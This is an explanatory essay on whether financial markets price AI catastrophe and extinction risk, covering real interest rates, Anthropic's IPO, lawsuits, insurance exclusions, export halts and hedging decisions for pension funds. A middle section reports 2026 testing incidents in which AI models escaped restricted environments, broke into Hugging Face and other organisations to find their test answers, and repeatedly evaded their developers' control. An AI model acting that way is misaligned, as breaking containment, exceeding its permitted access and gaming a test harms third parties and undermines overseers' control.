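Movements around releases show at most how beliefs change, but the level of real rates might show what investors believe now, if rates follow expected growth. The June 2026 version of the paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish supports that link. Andrews and Farboodi summarise it as finding that, across countries, medium-term real rates tend to be higher when people expect more growth and when growth later turns out to be higher. Earlier studies had found a modest or negative relationship.

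Part of the difference comes from how researchers allow for expected inflation. Many earlier studies guessed it from past inflation. In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds where they could, and otherwise took forecasts from a survey of professionals covering 89 countries. They also subtracted an allowance for default risk. To separate cause from correlation, they looked at surges in valuable patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons largely unrelated to interest rates.

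This is decent evidence about ordinary growth, but the data are more limited than they appear. US inflation-linked yields in the sample begin in 1999, so they cover only two non-overlapping ten-year periods by 2022. Applying the evidence to growth of 30% a year requires a very large extrapolation, and applying it to extinction relies on theory alone.

If the link holds even roughly, real rates are far too low for investors to be expecting an explosive boom soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) made this argument in *AGI and the EMH*, when the US ten-year real rate was 1.6%. They also pointed to a 50-year inflation-linked bond that Britain sold in autumn 2021 at a rate of −2.4%, which would reduce £100 to about £30 of purchasing power over the bond's life. Rates have since stayed far below the 31% that their formula gives for a boom. Klein, who writes the newsletter *The Overshoot*, finds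 that real yields remain meaningfully below their level at the start of the 1990s productivity boom. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center podcast recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

Some commentators attribute part of the recent rises in yields to AI. A Reuters columnist cites the scale of AI investment, which Goldman Sachs puts at $7.6 trillion over five years, and expectations of higher productivity. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, agrees that building data centres pushes rates up, but says that weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now. Rates can rise for these reasons even if nobody expects extinction or an especially large boom.

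A fear of extinction on Hubinger's scale would add about one percentage point to interest rates, which would be almost impossible to detect from their level. By Chow and colleagues' figures, the US ten-year real rate rose by more than two and a half points between March 2022 and January 2023, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to fight inflation. We don't know precisely what the real rate would be without AI, so we can't tell whether today's rate already includes an extra point for extinction.

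Pension funds make bond prices harder to interpret. They buy long inflation-linked bonds to match the pensions they owe, and because extinction would cancel those pensions too, they have reason to buy the bonds whatever they believe about AI. The British bond at −2.4% may therefore reflect some funds' pressing need to match their liabilities more than their trustees' view of how safe the next fifty years would be.

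### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's IPO looks like a more direct test, because buyers could have read the company's own warning about extinction. According to Anthropic (2026), it and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives a figure of $81.3 billion, which excludes the private sale and the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Either figure exceeds the previous record of $75 billion, which SpaceX set in June.

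Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reported strong demand for the shares, up to 20% of which were set aside for ordinary investors. Trading began on 19 November at 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows. The price fell as low as $73.85 the following week but recovered to $106.45 by 30 November, the highest close so far, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a summary of press reports that include CNBC's.

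The strong demand for Anthropic shares doesn't show that buyers think extinction is unlikely. The risk of extinction gives investors no reason to prefer one share to another, so someone who puts it at 50% can still sensibly choose Anthropic if it looks like the better investment in the futures where people survive.

The belief that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity may have attracted some buyers even though it frightens other people, because it is also a good reason to think that AI's makers will earn a great deal first. The seven technology companies may also have had commercial reasons to take a stake, since several sell the chips or computing power that AI developers need.

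Investors who expect human extinction have little influence on the price of Anthropic's shares. They could collect on a bet against the shares if disappointing profits made them fall, but not if humanity died out. They can refuse to buy, but a more eager buyer will then take the shares instead.

Weak demand would have been just as hard to interpret. The drop to $73.85 came during a wider fall in technology shares, and the price then rose 44% in about a week. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) lists other investor worries at the time, including the debt behind data centres and the lawmakers about to enter Congress after campaigning against them. A permanent extinction risk of 1% a year might reduce the value of a slow-growing share by a fifth, but nobody could detect that effect in a new share whose price moves twice as much in a week.

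### Whether an efficient market would have priced the risk

The efficient-market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect what investors know, because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by trading against it. Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that, if so, either investors were right that transformative AI was at least 30 to 50 years away, or they were badly wrong and someone who knew better could make money by betting on higher real rates. The gap between investors and forecasters is wide. By the autumn of 2023, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%, as Andrews and Farboodi note. The two groups could both be right if human-level AI would bring neither explosive growth nor disaster.

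The usual reply is that nobody can collect on a correct bet on extinction. Suppose a fund thinks the annual risk of extinction is one percentage point higher than prices imply. It borrows an inflation-linked bond with a single payment due in thirty years and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less. If other investors come to agree in time, the bond's price falls by about 26%. If they don't, the fund makes nothing on the trade and still has to pay fees for borrowing the bond.

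This reply is mostly right, but it overlooks people who can benefit before any extinction by borrowing and spending. Someone who believes there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years could borrow $100,000 at a real rate of 2%. They would owe about $122,000 at the end, but would see only a 50% chance of having to repay it. If enough people did this, real rates would rise.

I doubt that enough people could. <br>

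An investor who expects extinction could borrow to spend more now, but banks lend against income and property, and a borrower who survives will have less to live on after repaying the loan. A pension fund can't do this at all, because its trustees have no right to spend members' money early. Traders usually correct a wrong price with large sums from clients who expect to enjoy the profits, but clients who bet correctly on extinction wouldn't be alive to enjoy them.

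People who expect an AI boom don't face this problem, because they can bet on higher interest rates and live to spend the winnings. The efficient-market argument is therefore much stronger against a boom than against extinction. It still provides some evidence against extinction that follows several years of spectacular growth, because investors who foresaw the growth could profit from it, and their trades should raise long-term real rates well before the danger arrived. Investors couldn't profit in this way from foreseeing a disaster that came before the growth, so low real rates are hardly any evidence against one.

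## Tracing lesser AI catastrophes to company earnings

Unlike extinction, a lesser AI catastrophe could hurt some companies much more than others. No such catastrophe has happened yet. The closest evidence comes from two events in 2026. AI models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and US export restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers.

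### The testing incidents and what followed

In mid-July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got out of a restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Angelo Calvello, a consultant and pension trustee, describes the episode in Institutional Investor and adds that Anthropic disclosed a similar one days later. A configuration error had let its Claude models reach the internet during tests, and they got into the systems of three organisations, two of which did not know until Anthropic told them.

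The direct damage seems to have been small. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, and OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected its own customers' data or its services. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the models had done, but *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Others may also make claims. *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes* (Marcus, 2026) cites a September report in which OpenAI said it had notified "dozens of third parties" whose security its models may have bypassed or whose websites they may have disrupted.

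Investors remained enthusiastic about Anthropic after its own incidents. The company's valuation rose 55%, from $965 billion in a private funding round in May to about $1.5 trillion in November, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that Anthropic also increased the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares. One fund manager told Krudy that the valuation was too high, but his stated doubts were about competition and the size of the market. This evidence doesn't rule out a cost from the incidents, since Anthropic's value might have risen further without them.

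### Lawsuits and the limits of insurance

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about both. According to the state, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) took part in the attack over about two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI had left protections off its experimental models, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

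The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and that the company obstructed the investigation. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. California still has to prove its case. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that experimental models got past its controls, and said it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring.

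The suit relies on California's unfair business practices law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. The total penalty would depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. As hypothetical examples, counting 80 incidents would bring penalties of $400,000, while counting a million misled customers would bring $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost more than the penalties, because it might delay every later product.

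Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. That case concerns a product people chose to use, whereas most of the people affected by the tests in California's case had never heard of them, which makes it harder for a developer to limit its liability through terms of service.

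The largest known AI payout so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay to settle a copyright case, which did not involve a safety failure. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that Anthropic was using its own resources to help pay. The settlement is only 0.1% of what the company was worth in November 2026. A frontier developer can evidently pay over a billion dollars to settle a lawsuit and remain attractive to investors, so a lawsuit would have to be far larger, or come with a restrictive court order, to change the value of its shares much.

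Insurance would cover little of a very large claim. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person said the figure was too high, but everybody agreed that the cover fell far short of what lawsuits might cost the company. OpenAI was considering self-insuring by setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Anthropic has since warned in its prospectus that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. According to EconoFact, insurers are wary partly because they have no reliable data to predict AI losses.

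Companies that only use AI may also lose insurance cover. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published forms that exclude claims arising from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) explains that the broadest form excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as those from advertising. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that an insurance marketplace searched state filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, with 2,369 already in force.

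Under the broadest exclusion form, a builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job, even if people did the rest of the work. Rosanes notes that when insurers began limiting cover for cyberattacks, businesses could buy separate cyber insurance, but they had no equivalent state-regulated product for generative AI.

The filings show what insurers are preparing to exclude, but not how many businesses have lost cover. Large losses did not prompt them. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date". For a fund that owns both the insurers and their customers, an exclusion mostly moves a loss from one holding to another. But the fund is worse off overall if a customer goes bankrupt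 over a bill that a large insurer could easily have paid.

### When a government stops sales or takes a stake

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all its customers to ensure compliance, according to Business Standard's account of its prospectus in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The halt lasted less than a month, but it shows that export restrictions can stop domestic sales too. Neither report gives a figure for the lost revenue.

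A longer halt would be expensive because a developer has to keep paying for computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has made multibillion-dollar commitments to cloud providers, while its customers can leave at any time. Suppose a developer takes in $100, owes $70 for computing power and spends $20 on everything else. A 20% fall in revenue would turn its $10 profit into a $10 loss.

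Calvello mentions a petition for a slowdown, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Andrew McCollum and Sanjay Joshi of Hymans Robertson, a British pensions consultancy, write in Actuarial Post's *Recent AI developments* that regulation and slower deployment could reduce AI companies' profits and change the pace of productivity gains elsewhere. A bank or a retailer could therefore lose value in a pause if its share price reflects expectations that AI will soon cut its costs.

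A licensing regime would probably hurt the largest developers less than a pause. They could keep selling once they had a licence, and the cost of getting one might keep out smaller rivals. Rules can also move profits between companies. A ban on open-weight models, for example, would raise costs for businesses that run these free models and remove some competition for companies that sell access to closed ones. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that days after the news about Hugging Face, a group of companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter urging the US government not to impose such a ban. Anthropic didn't sign the letter. OpenAI and Google signed it later, even though a ban might have brought them customers.

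The government could also take a stake in a company. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky, who said some people fear that talk of doom will lead the White House to do this and dilute existing shareholders. How much they would lose depends on the price the government pays. If it paid full value for new shares, existing shareholders would own a smaller part of a company with more cash, and at first would lose nothing. If it paid nothing and ended up with 10%, they would lose a tenth of the value of their investment. The US government's purchase of about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, which was unrelated to fear of AI, fell between these cases because the government paid less than the market price.

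Nolan lists outright nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but a court would have to put a value on profits that investors can't agree about.

### Lost customers and shared failures

Anthropic's best-documented customer loss came from a dispute over its safety limits. The company refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but that an appeals court upheld the designation in September and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

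Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses" from these events, and that commercial customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. An investor therefore can't assume that a more cautious developer has safer revenue. A hospital or bank might leave a careless developer, but Anthropic has already lost government business because of its caution.

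Some failures would reach many companies at once. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, every business that relied on them lost access at the same time, whatever its industry. A fund that owns a bank, a retailer and a software company may look diversified but still depend heavily on one AI supplier.

Financial markets could have the same weakness. In *The next systemic risk*, Thakar, who advises pension funds at the consultancy LCP, describes how trading systems built on similar AI models might all sell at once in a crisis. He thinks that diversification and engagement can often reduce the risks of a single company and that asset allocation can help with market-wide risks, but that risks to the financial system itself are much harder to manage. McCollum and Joshi add that AI disruption could weaken the employer that backs a company pension scheme. The employer might then be unable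 to make up investment losses just when members need it to.

### What a forced halt could cost a fund

The following numbers are an illustration, with no claim that they are the right ones. Suppose that 30% of a fund is in shares that depend on AI. A government forces a halt to AI development, which cuts the price of those shares by 50% and of everything else by 10%. The fund loses

0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 10% = 22%

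If the chance of such a halt is 3% a year, the expected loss is 3% of 22%, or 0.66% a year. With w for the portion of the fund in AI shares, a for their fall, b for the fall in everything else and p for the yearly probability, the formula is

expected yearly loss = p × [w × a + (1 − w) × b]

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change from the illustration | Loss in a halt | Expected loss per year |
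|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.66% |
| AI shares are 15% of the fund | 16% | 0.48% |
| AI shares are 45% of the fund | 28% | 0.84% |
| AI shares fall by 25% | 14.5% | 0.44% |
| AI shares fall by 75% | 29.5% | 0.89% |
| Other assets don't fall | 15% | 0.45% |
| Other assets fall by 20% | 29% | 0.87% |
| Probability is 1% a year | 22% | 0.22% |
| Probability is 10% a year | 22% | 2.2% |

The probability is the hardest input to estimate, and it can change the answer by a factor of ten. The fall in other assets also matters more than it might seem. Each extra percentage point of that fall reduces the fund's value by 0.7 points, compared with 0.3 points for an equal fall in AI shares, so a trustee who studies only AI developers could miss almost a third of the loss in the original example.

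An average loss of 0.66% a year also understates how severe the loss from a halt would be. In most years the fund loses nothing, but there is about a 26% chance of at least one halt over ten years, and after a 22% loss the fund needs a 28% gain to recover. The recovery time depends on how long the halt lasts. After one as short as Anthropic's in June, prices might recover within weeks, but a trustee who sold in a panic would have made the loss permanent.

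Selling AI shares in advance isn't clearly the answer either. Each dollar moved from AI shares to other assets reduces the expected loss by p × (a − b), which here is 3% of 40 cents, or 1.2 cents a year. Selling loses money on average if AI shares beat the rest of the fund by more than about 1.2 percentage points in years without a halt. If share prices already reflect a 3% chance of a halt, AI shares should return roughly that much extra in those years, and the trustee gains nothing on average by selling.

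### Danger as a reason to buy AI

Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks fear of AI can be good for the companies that make it. Singh argues in Peck's article that companies and governments will have to spend on AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI, so spending they could have put off will become compulsory and AI companies' revenues will rise.

There is some sign of this. Perrigo reports that soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to develop AI tools for defence against cyberattacks. But customers don't have to buy protection from the company that frightened them. The alliance's tools are to be open-source, so OpenAI or Anthropic may earn little from them, whereas Nvidia could sell more chips to the people who run them.

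Singh's argument also depends on governments responding to danger by buying AI. In June the US government restricted two powerful models over its concerns about them, and Anthropic couldn't sell them to anyone for a while. Fear could therefore raise a developer's sales when it is moderate but stop them if it grows. Peck limits the claim that doom is good for AI companies to "at least in the short term".

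Even where Singh is right, the benefit is much smaller for a universal owner than for someone who holds only AI shares. If a bank has to spend another $10 million on AI defences, the seller's revenue and the bank's costs both rise by that amount. For a fund that owns both companies, the two mostly cancel out. The fund gains only if the defences prevent losses larger than their cost, and the bank wouldn't have faced those losses if the danger had never arisen.

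### Whether these are just ordinary business risks

Every cost described so far could appear in an analyst's model under a familiar heading such as litigation or regulation. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, told Peck that he worries far less about AI ending humanity than about "operational or security failures with real financial consequences". On this view, investors can set extinction aside. His example of such a failure is CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after its faulty software update crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024.

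For most decisions an analyst makes about a company, Malek is right. Even California's lawyers dismiss "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI in their complaint and call the attack a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. Marsh's Nick Studer likewise told analysts that one main category of AI risk is an evolution of existing risks, and that he wasn't certain anything "totally unique to AI" existed for insurers.

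But an analyst who never thinks about extinction will find it harder to estimate the chance of a forced halt, because that chance depends partly on what employees, voters and officials believe. The same California complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and similar fears led to the petition for a slowdown. Even an analyst who thinks those people are wrong needs to estimate how likely they are to bring about a halt.

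Calvello goes further and calls frontier AI safety an "unpriced" investment risk because asset owners rarely ask about it when they choose investments, even though they routinely check credit and cyber risks. That is a reasonable complaint about asset owners, but it isn't evidence about prices. Other investors may have priced in the risk without asking about it, and the record of Anthropic's shares is too short to tell.

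The CrowdStrike comparison is also less useful for much larger harms. CrowdStrike's shares recovered after engineers withdrew the faulty update, but nobody could withdraw an engineered disease that had killed a million people. The AI developer's shareholders could lose their whole investment, but limited liability means they wouldn't have to pay for any further harm. If an AI system made by a company worth $1.5 trillion did $5 trillion of damage, at least $3.5 trillion would fall on other people and businesses. An analyst who looked only at the developer's earnings would leave out that $3.5 trillion, although a universal owner would bear part of it through its other holdings.

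## Deciding how much weight to give a risk with no agreed probability

When trustees buy protection against losses, they usually know roughly how often those losses happen. For an AI catastrophe they have only estimates, which range from almost zero to near certainty. Investors have several rules for such cases, and these can lead to opposite decisions for the same fund.

### One hedge and three rules

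Suppose a fund holds $100 million and faces a 2% chance each year of a collapse that halves its value but leaves markets working. The fund can buy a hedge that costs $1 million a year and pays $20 million in a collapse. With the hedge, the fund ends a normal year with $99 million instead of $100 million, and a collapse year with $69 million instead of $50 million.

The simplest rule is to go by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The expected payout is 2% of $20 million, or $400,000, and the price is $1 million. The hedge therefore loses 0.6% of the fund a year on average, and a trustee who follows this rule should refuse it. The trustee should buy it if the chance of a collapse is above 5% a year. A trustee who puts equal trust in an adviser who says 1% and another who says 10% should use the average, 5.5%, and buy the hedge.

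A trustee who has no idea of the probability might instead prepare for the worst plausible case. Under this rule the trustee would buy the hedge, because the worst case is $69 million with it and $50 million without it. But the price has almost no effect on the decision. The trustee would still buy the hedge at $19 million a year, because $51 million is more than $50 million.

Some people ignore any risk below a fixed cut-off. Nordhaus's *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives the example of building codes that allow for the "100-year earthquake", which has at least a 1% chance each year, and disregard anything rarer. A 5% cut-off would rule out the hedge. The collapse would count under a 1% cut-off, but the trustee would still need another rule to decide how much to pay for the hedge.

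The result also depends on the period considered. For example, the worried experts' estimate of 0.3% a year falls below a 1% cut-off, but it adds up to a one-in-five chance by 2100.

### Who should still buy the hedge

Each dollar spent on the hedge returns 40 cents on average. An investor might still want it if a dollar in the collapse is worth at least two and a half times as much to them as a dollar in a normal year. If the fund is the investor's only wealth, halving it makes an extra dollar worth twice as much when γ, the measure of risk aversion from the pricing formulas, is 1, four times as much when it is 2, and 16 times as much when it is 4. An investor with a γ of 1 should refuse the hedge. At 2 it is barely worth buying, since the payout itself makes further dollars less valuable, and at 4 it is clearly worth buying.

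A pension scheme that has to pay members every month and is backed by a financially weak employer is in a position like the last of these. A university endowment that can cut its spending and wait for prices to recover has much less reason to buy.

The seller might also fail in the collapse. If it failed in 40% of collapses, the expected payout would drop to 0.24% of the fund and the net cost would rise to 0.76%. The investor with a γ of 2 should now refuse, while the one with a γ of 4 should still buy. The worst-case rule reverses if the seller could plausibly fail. The worst case with the hedge is then $49 million, because the fund has paid for protection and received none, so an investor following the rule should not buy.

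Like any other contract, the hedge pays nothing if humanity goes extinct, so a trustee has to leave extinction out of the 2%. If extinction accounted for a quarter of that 2%, the expected payout from a reliable seller would be 0.3% of the fund instead of 0.4%. A growing fear of extinction is therefore no reason to pay more for the hedge.

### How rare disasters affect prices

The 40% failure rate comes from *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006), which applies it to a safer kind of promise, short-term government debt. It is the assumed chance that a government partly defaults on that debt during an economic disaster, usually through inflation. Barro based this on 60 occasions in the twentieth century when GDP per person fell by at least 15% in one of 35 countries. A country had about a 1.7% chance of entering such a disaster in any year, and the average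 fall was 29%.

Barro was trying to explain why shares had returned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government debt. With a γ of 4 and no disasters, his model predicted a gap of only 0.16 points. Adding the disasters raised it to 3.6 points, or 5.4 after allowing for company borrowing. With a γ of 3, the 5.4-point gap drops to 2.4.

If Barro is right, investors demand higher returns for bearing the risk of rare disasters, even during long periods when none occur. The lack of any AI catastrophe so far therefore wouldn't prevent markets from pricing one. But all 60 disasters in Barro's data left survivors to spend money. With a relative risk aversion (γ) of 4, an extra dollar is worth about 1.9 times as much after a 15% fall in consumption and about 60 times as much after a 64% fall, the largest in the data, but it is worth nothing after extinction.

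Government debt is usually considered a safe asset, but it has protected investors in some disasters and not others. In the Great Depression, shares lost an average of 15.3% a year after inflation in the countries with data, while short-term government debt gained 7.5%. In the Second World War, shares lost 13.5% a year and short-term government debt lost 18%. Government debt might protect a fund if an AI-caused crash left public finances sound, but not if the disaster led governments to inflate away their debts.

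### When the tail dominates the sum

Expected value can also fail to give a finite answer when very large losses are possible. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, and each loss ten times larger is only five times less likely. The $1 billion loss adds $100 million to the expected cost, the $10 billion loss adds $200 million, the $100 billion loss adds $400 million, and the total grows without limit. This can happen when a probability distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that it gives extreme outcomes relatively high probabilities.

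Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails arise when people don't understand a system well. They can learn about ordinary outcomes from past data but very little about extremes, and allowing for that ignorance raises the estimated probability of extremes. In his "dismal theorem", the expected benefit of having one more dollar in the future becomes infinite. A finite answer requires a limit on how bad the loss of civilisation would be, and the answer depends heavily on that limit.

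Weitzman's example was climate change. Working roughly from 22 studies, he put a 5% chance on eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance on warming above 20°C, and admitted that these figures were "wildly uncertain". He objected to analysts treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among a few comparable risks, but thought climate change was more serious, partly on intuition. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know much about their orbits and past collisions. By that standard, advanced AI deserves more worry than asteroids because nobody has a record of how it behaves.

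Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs special conditions. Suppose the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility, the average of how well off people are, is then finite as long as

γ < k + 2

so a fat tail isn't enough to produce an infinite loss if γ is low. Nordhaus also found that historical falls in consumption don't have fat enough tails to trigger the theorem. And he thought its assumptions led to absurd advice, such as spending $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance that it would hit Earth. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular theorem.

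The most useful point for an investor in Nordhaus's reply is that if no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, those strikes shouldn't affect the choice of policy, however terrible they would be. Similarly, a fund can't prevent extinction by choosing between shares and bonds, so the risk of extinction shouldn't affect that choice. Weitzman's argument still matters to the fund for catastrophes that people survive, because an analyst who ignores the tail might leave out most of the expected cost.

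Nordhaus also suggests a better way to use a cut-off, which is to repeat the calculation with cut-offs of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% a year and stop when the decision no longer changes.

### Pascal's mugging

In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the promised reward until even a one in a quadrillion chance of it seems worth more than the wallet. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. The objection for AI is that anyone could dictate a pension fund's decisions by describing a large enough disaster, however weak the evidence. Someone else could then demand the opposite by claiming that AI will save humanity from a plague.

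The usual reply is that published estimates near 10% aren't tiny. Hubinger's minimum estimate of about 1% a year isn't far below the 1.7% that Barro used to explain much of the return on shares. Even the sceptical forecasters' figure of 0.12% by 2100 is about one in 800, far higher than one in a quadrillion. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting the value of a vast future population.

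If the estimates have some basis, this reply answers the objection that the danger itself is too unlikely to consider, but it doesn't show that any particular action would help. Even if the chance of extinction were 10%, the chance that a fund's vote would prevent it might be only one in a billion. A fund that justified its vote by the size of the disaster alone would then face the Pascal's mugging objection again.

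### Scenarios and tests that start from ruin

Trustees can learn something about their fund without agreeing on a probability. In scenario analysis, they describe several possible futures and estimate what each would do to the fund. A single figure for p(doom) isn't enough to build these futures, as Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make clear by splitting it into four probabilities:

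p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that an AI with good goals fails to correct them when it needs to. If all four are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. If transformative AI is certain to arrive and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are 30%, 30% and 50%, p(doom) is about 20%. The totals are almost the same, but AI shares could be worth very different amounts in the two cases, because transformative AI has an even chance of never arriving in the first and is certain to arrive in the second.

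In a reverse stress test, trustees assume the fund has been ruined and work out what could have caused it. For the earlier fund, with 30% of its money in AI shares, ruin could mean losing half its value while it still owes pensions. Even if the AI shares became worthless, its other holdings would have to fall by 29% to ruin it. The trustees should therefore spend less time on a crash in AI shares alone and more on events that would hurt all the fund's holdings, such as a long power failure or a banking crisis. They can prepare for some of these, for example by keeping enough cash to pay pensions for several months.

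Extinction would also ruin the fund, but the test doesn't identify anything trustees could change in the portfolio. Thakar calls such scenarios "speculative" but still advises pension funds to add AI to their risk registers, the lists of dangers that trustees regularly review. Adding it takes little effort and doesn't require agreement on how likely extinction is.

### How investors treated other catastrophes

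Nuclear war is the closest precedent for a danger that might leave no survivors. The economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott, whom Barro quotes, argued that fear of it must have been higher before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than after, yet real interest rates didn't move as a disaster model would predict. Barro answered that fear of nuclear war makes people want safe assets, which lowers rates, but also makes them doubt that governments will repay, which raises rates. The behavior of rates therefore doesn't show that investors ignored the danger.

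Pandemics have a better record because people survive them and can settle contracts afterwards. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds whose buyers would lose money in a severe pandemic, and in 2020 the scheme paid out about $196 million to poor countries. Investors were evidently willing to take on the risk for a price. Share prices had reflected the risk less well, and the S&P 500 fell by about a third in five weeks in early 2020 before regaining its peak by August.

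CalPERS, California's large public pension fund, ended a programme of hedges against market crashes shortly before a crash, and missed a payout that press reports put at more than $1 billion. It said it had cheaper ways to limit losses, and the decision may have been reasonable. A hedge with a negative expected value looks wasteful in nearly every year, and one crash doesn't prove that it was worth buying. But a fund that drops its hedge after a few quiet years has paid for protection that it won't have in a crash.

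Climate change has had more effect on how funds work. Since 2021, British law has required the largest workplace pension schemes to test themselves against at least two climate scenarios. These tests can give false comfort. In 2023 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter warned that many of the scenarios in use were far too mild, and that some showed only small losses from extreme warming. A trustee who tests for AI risk in the same way could repeat the mistake by considering only a modest fall in technology shares.

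A carbon tax or a flood hurts some companies more than others, which gave investors a reason to trade on climate change. Climate change is therefore a useful precedent for AI regulation and lesser AI catastrophes, but nuclear risk is a closer precedent for extinction.

### What society should pay, and what an investor should trade

Economists have tried to calculate how much is worth spending to prevent an AI catastrophe. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if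 people place no value on future generations.

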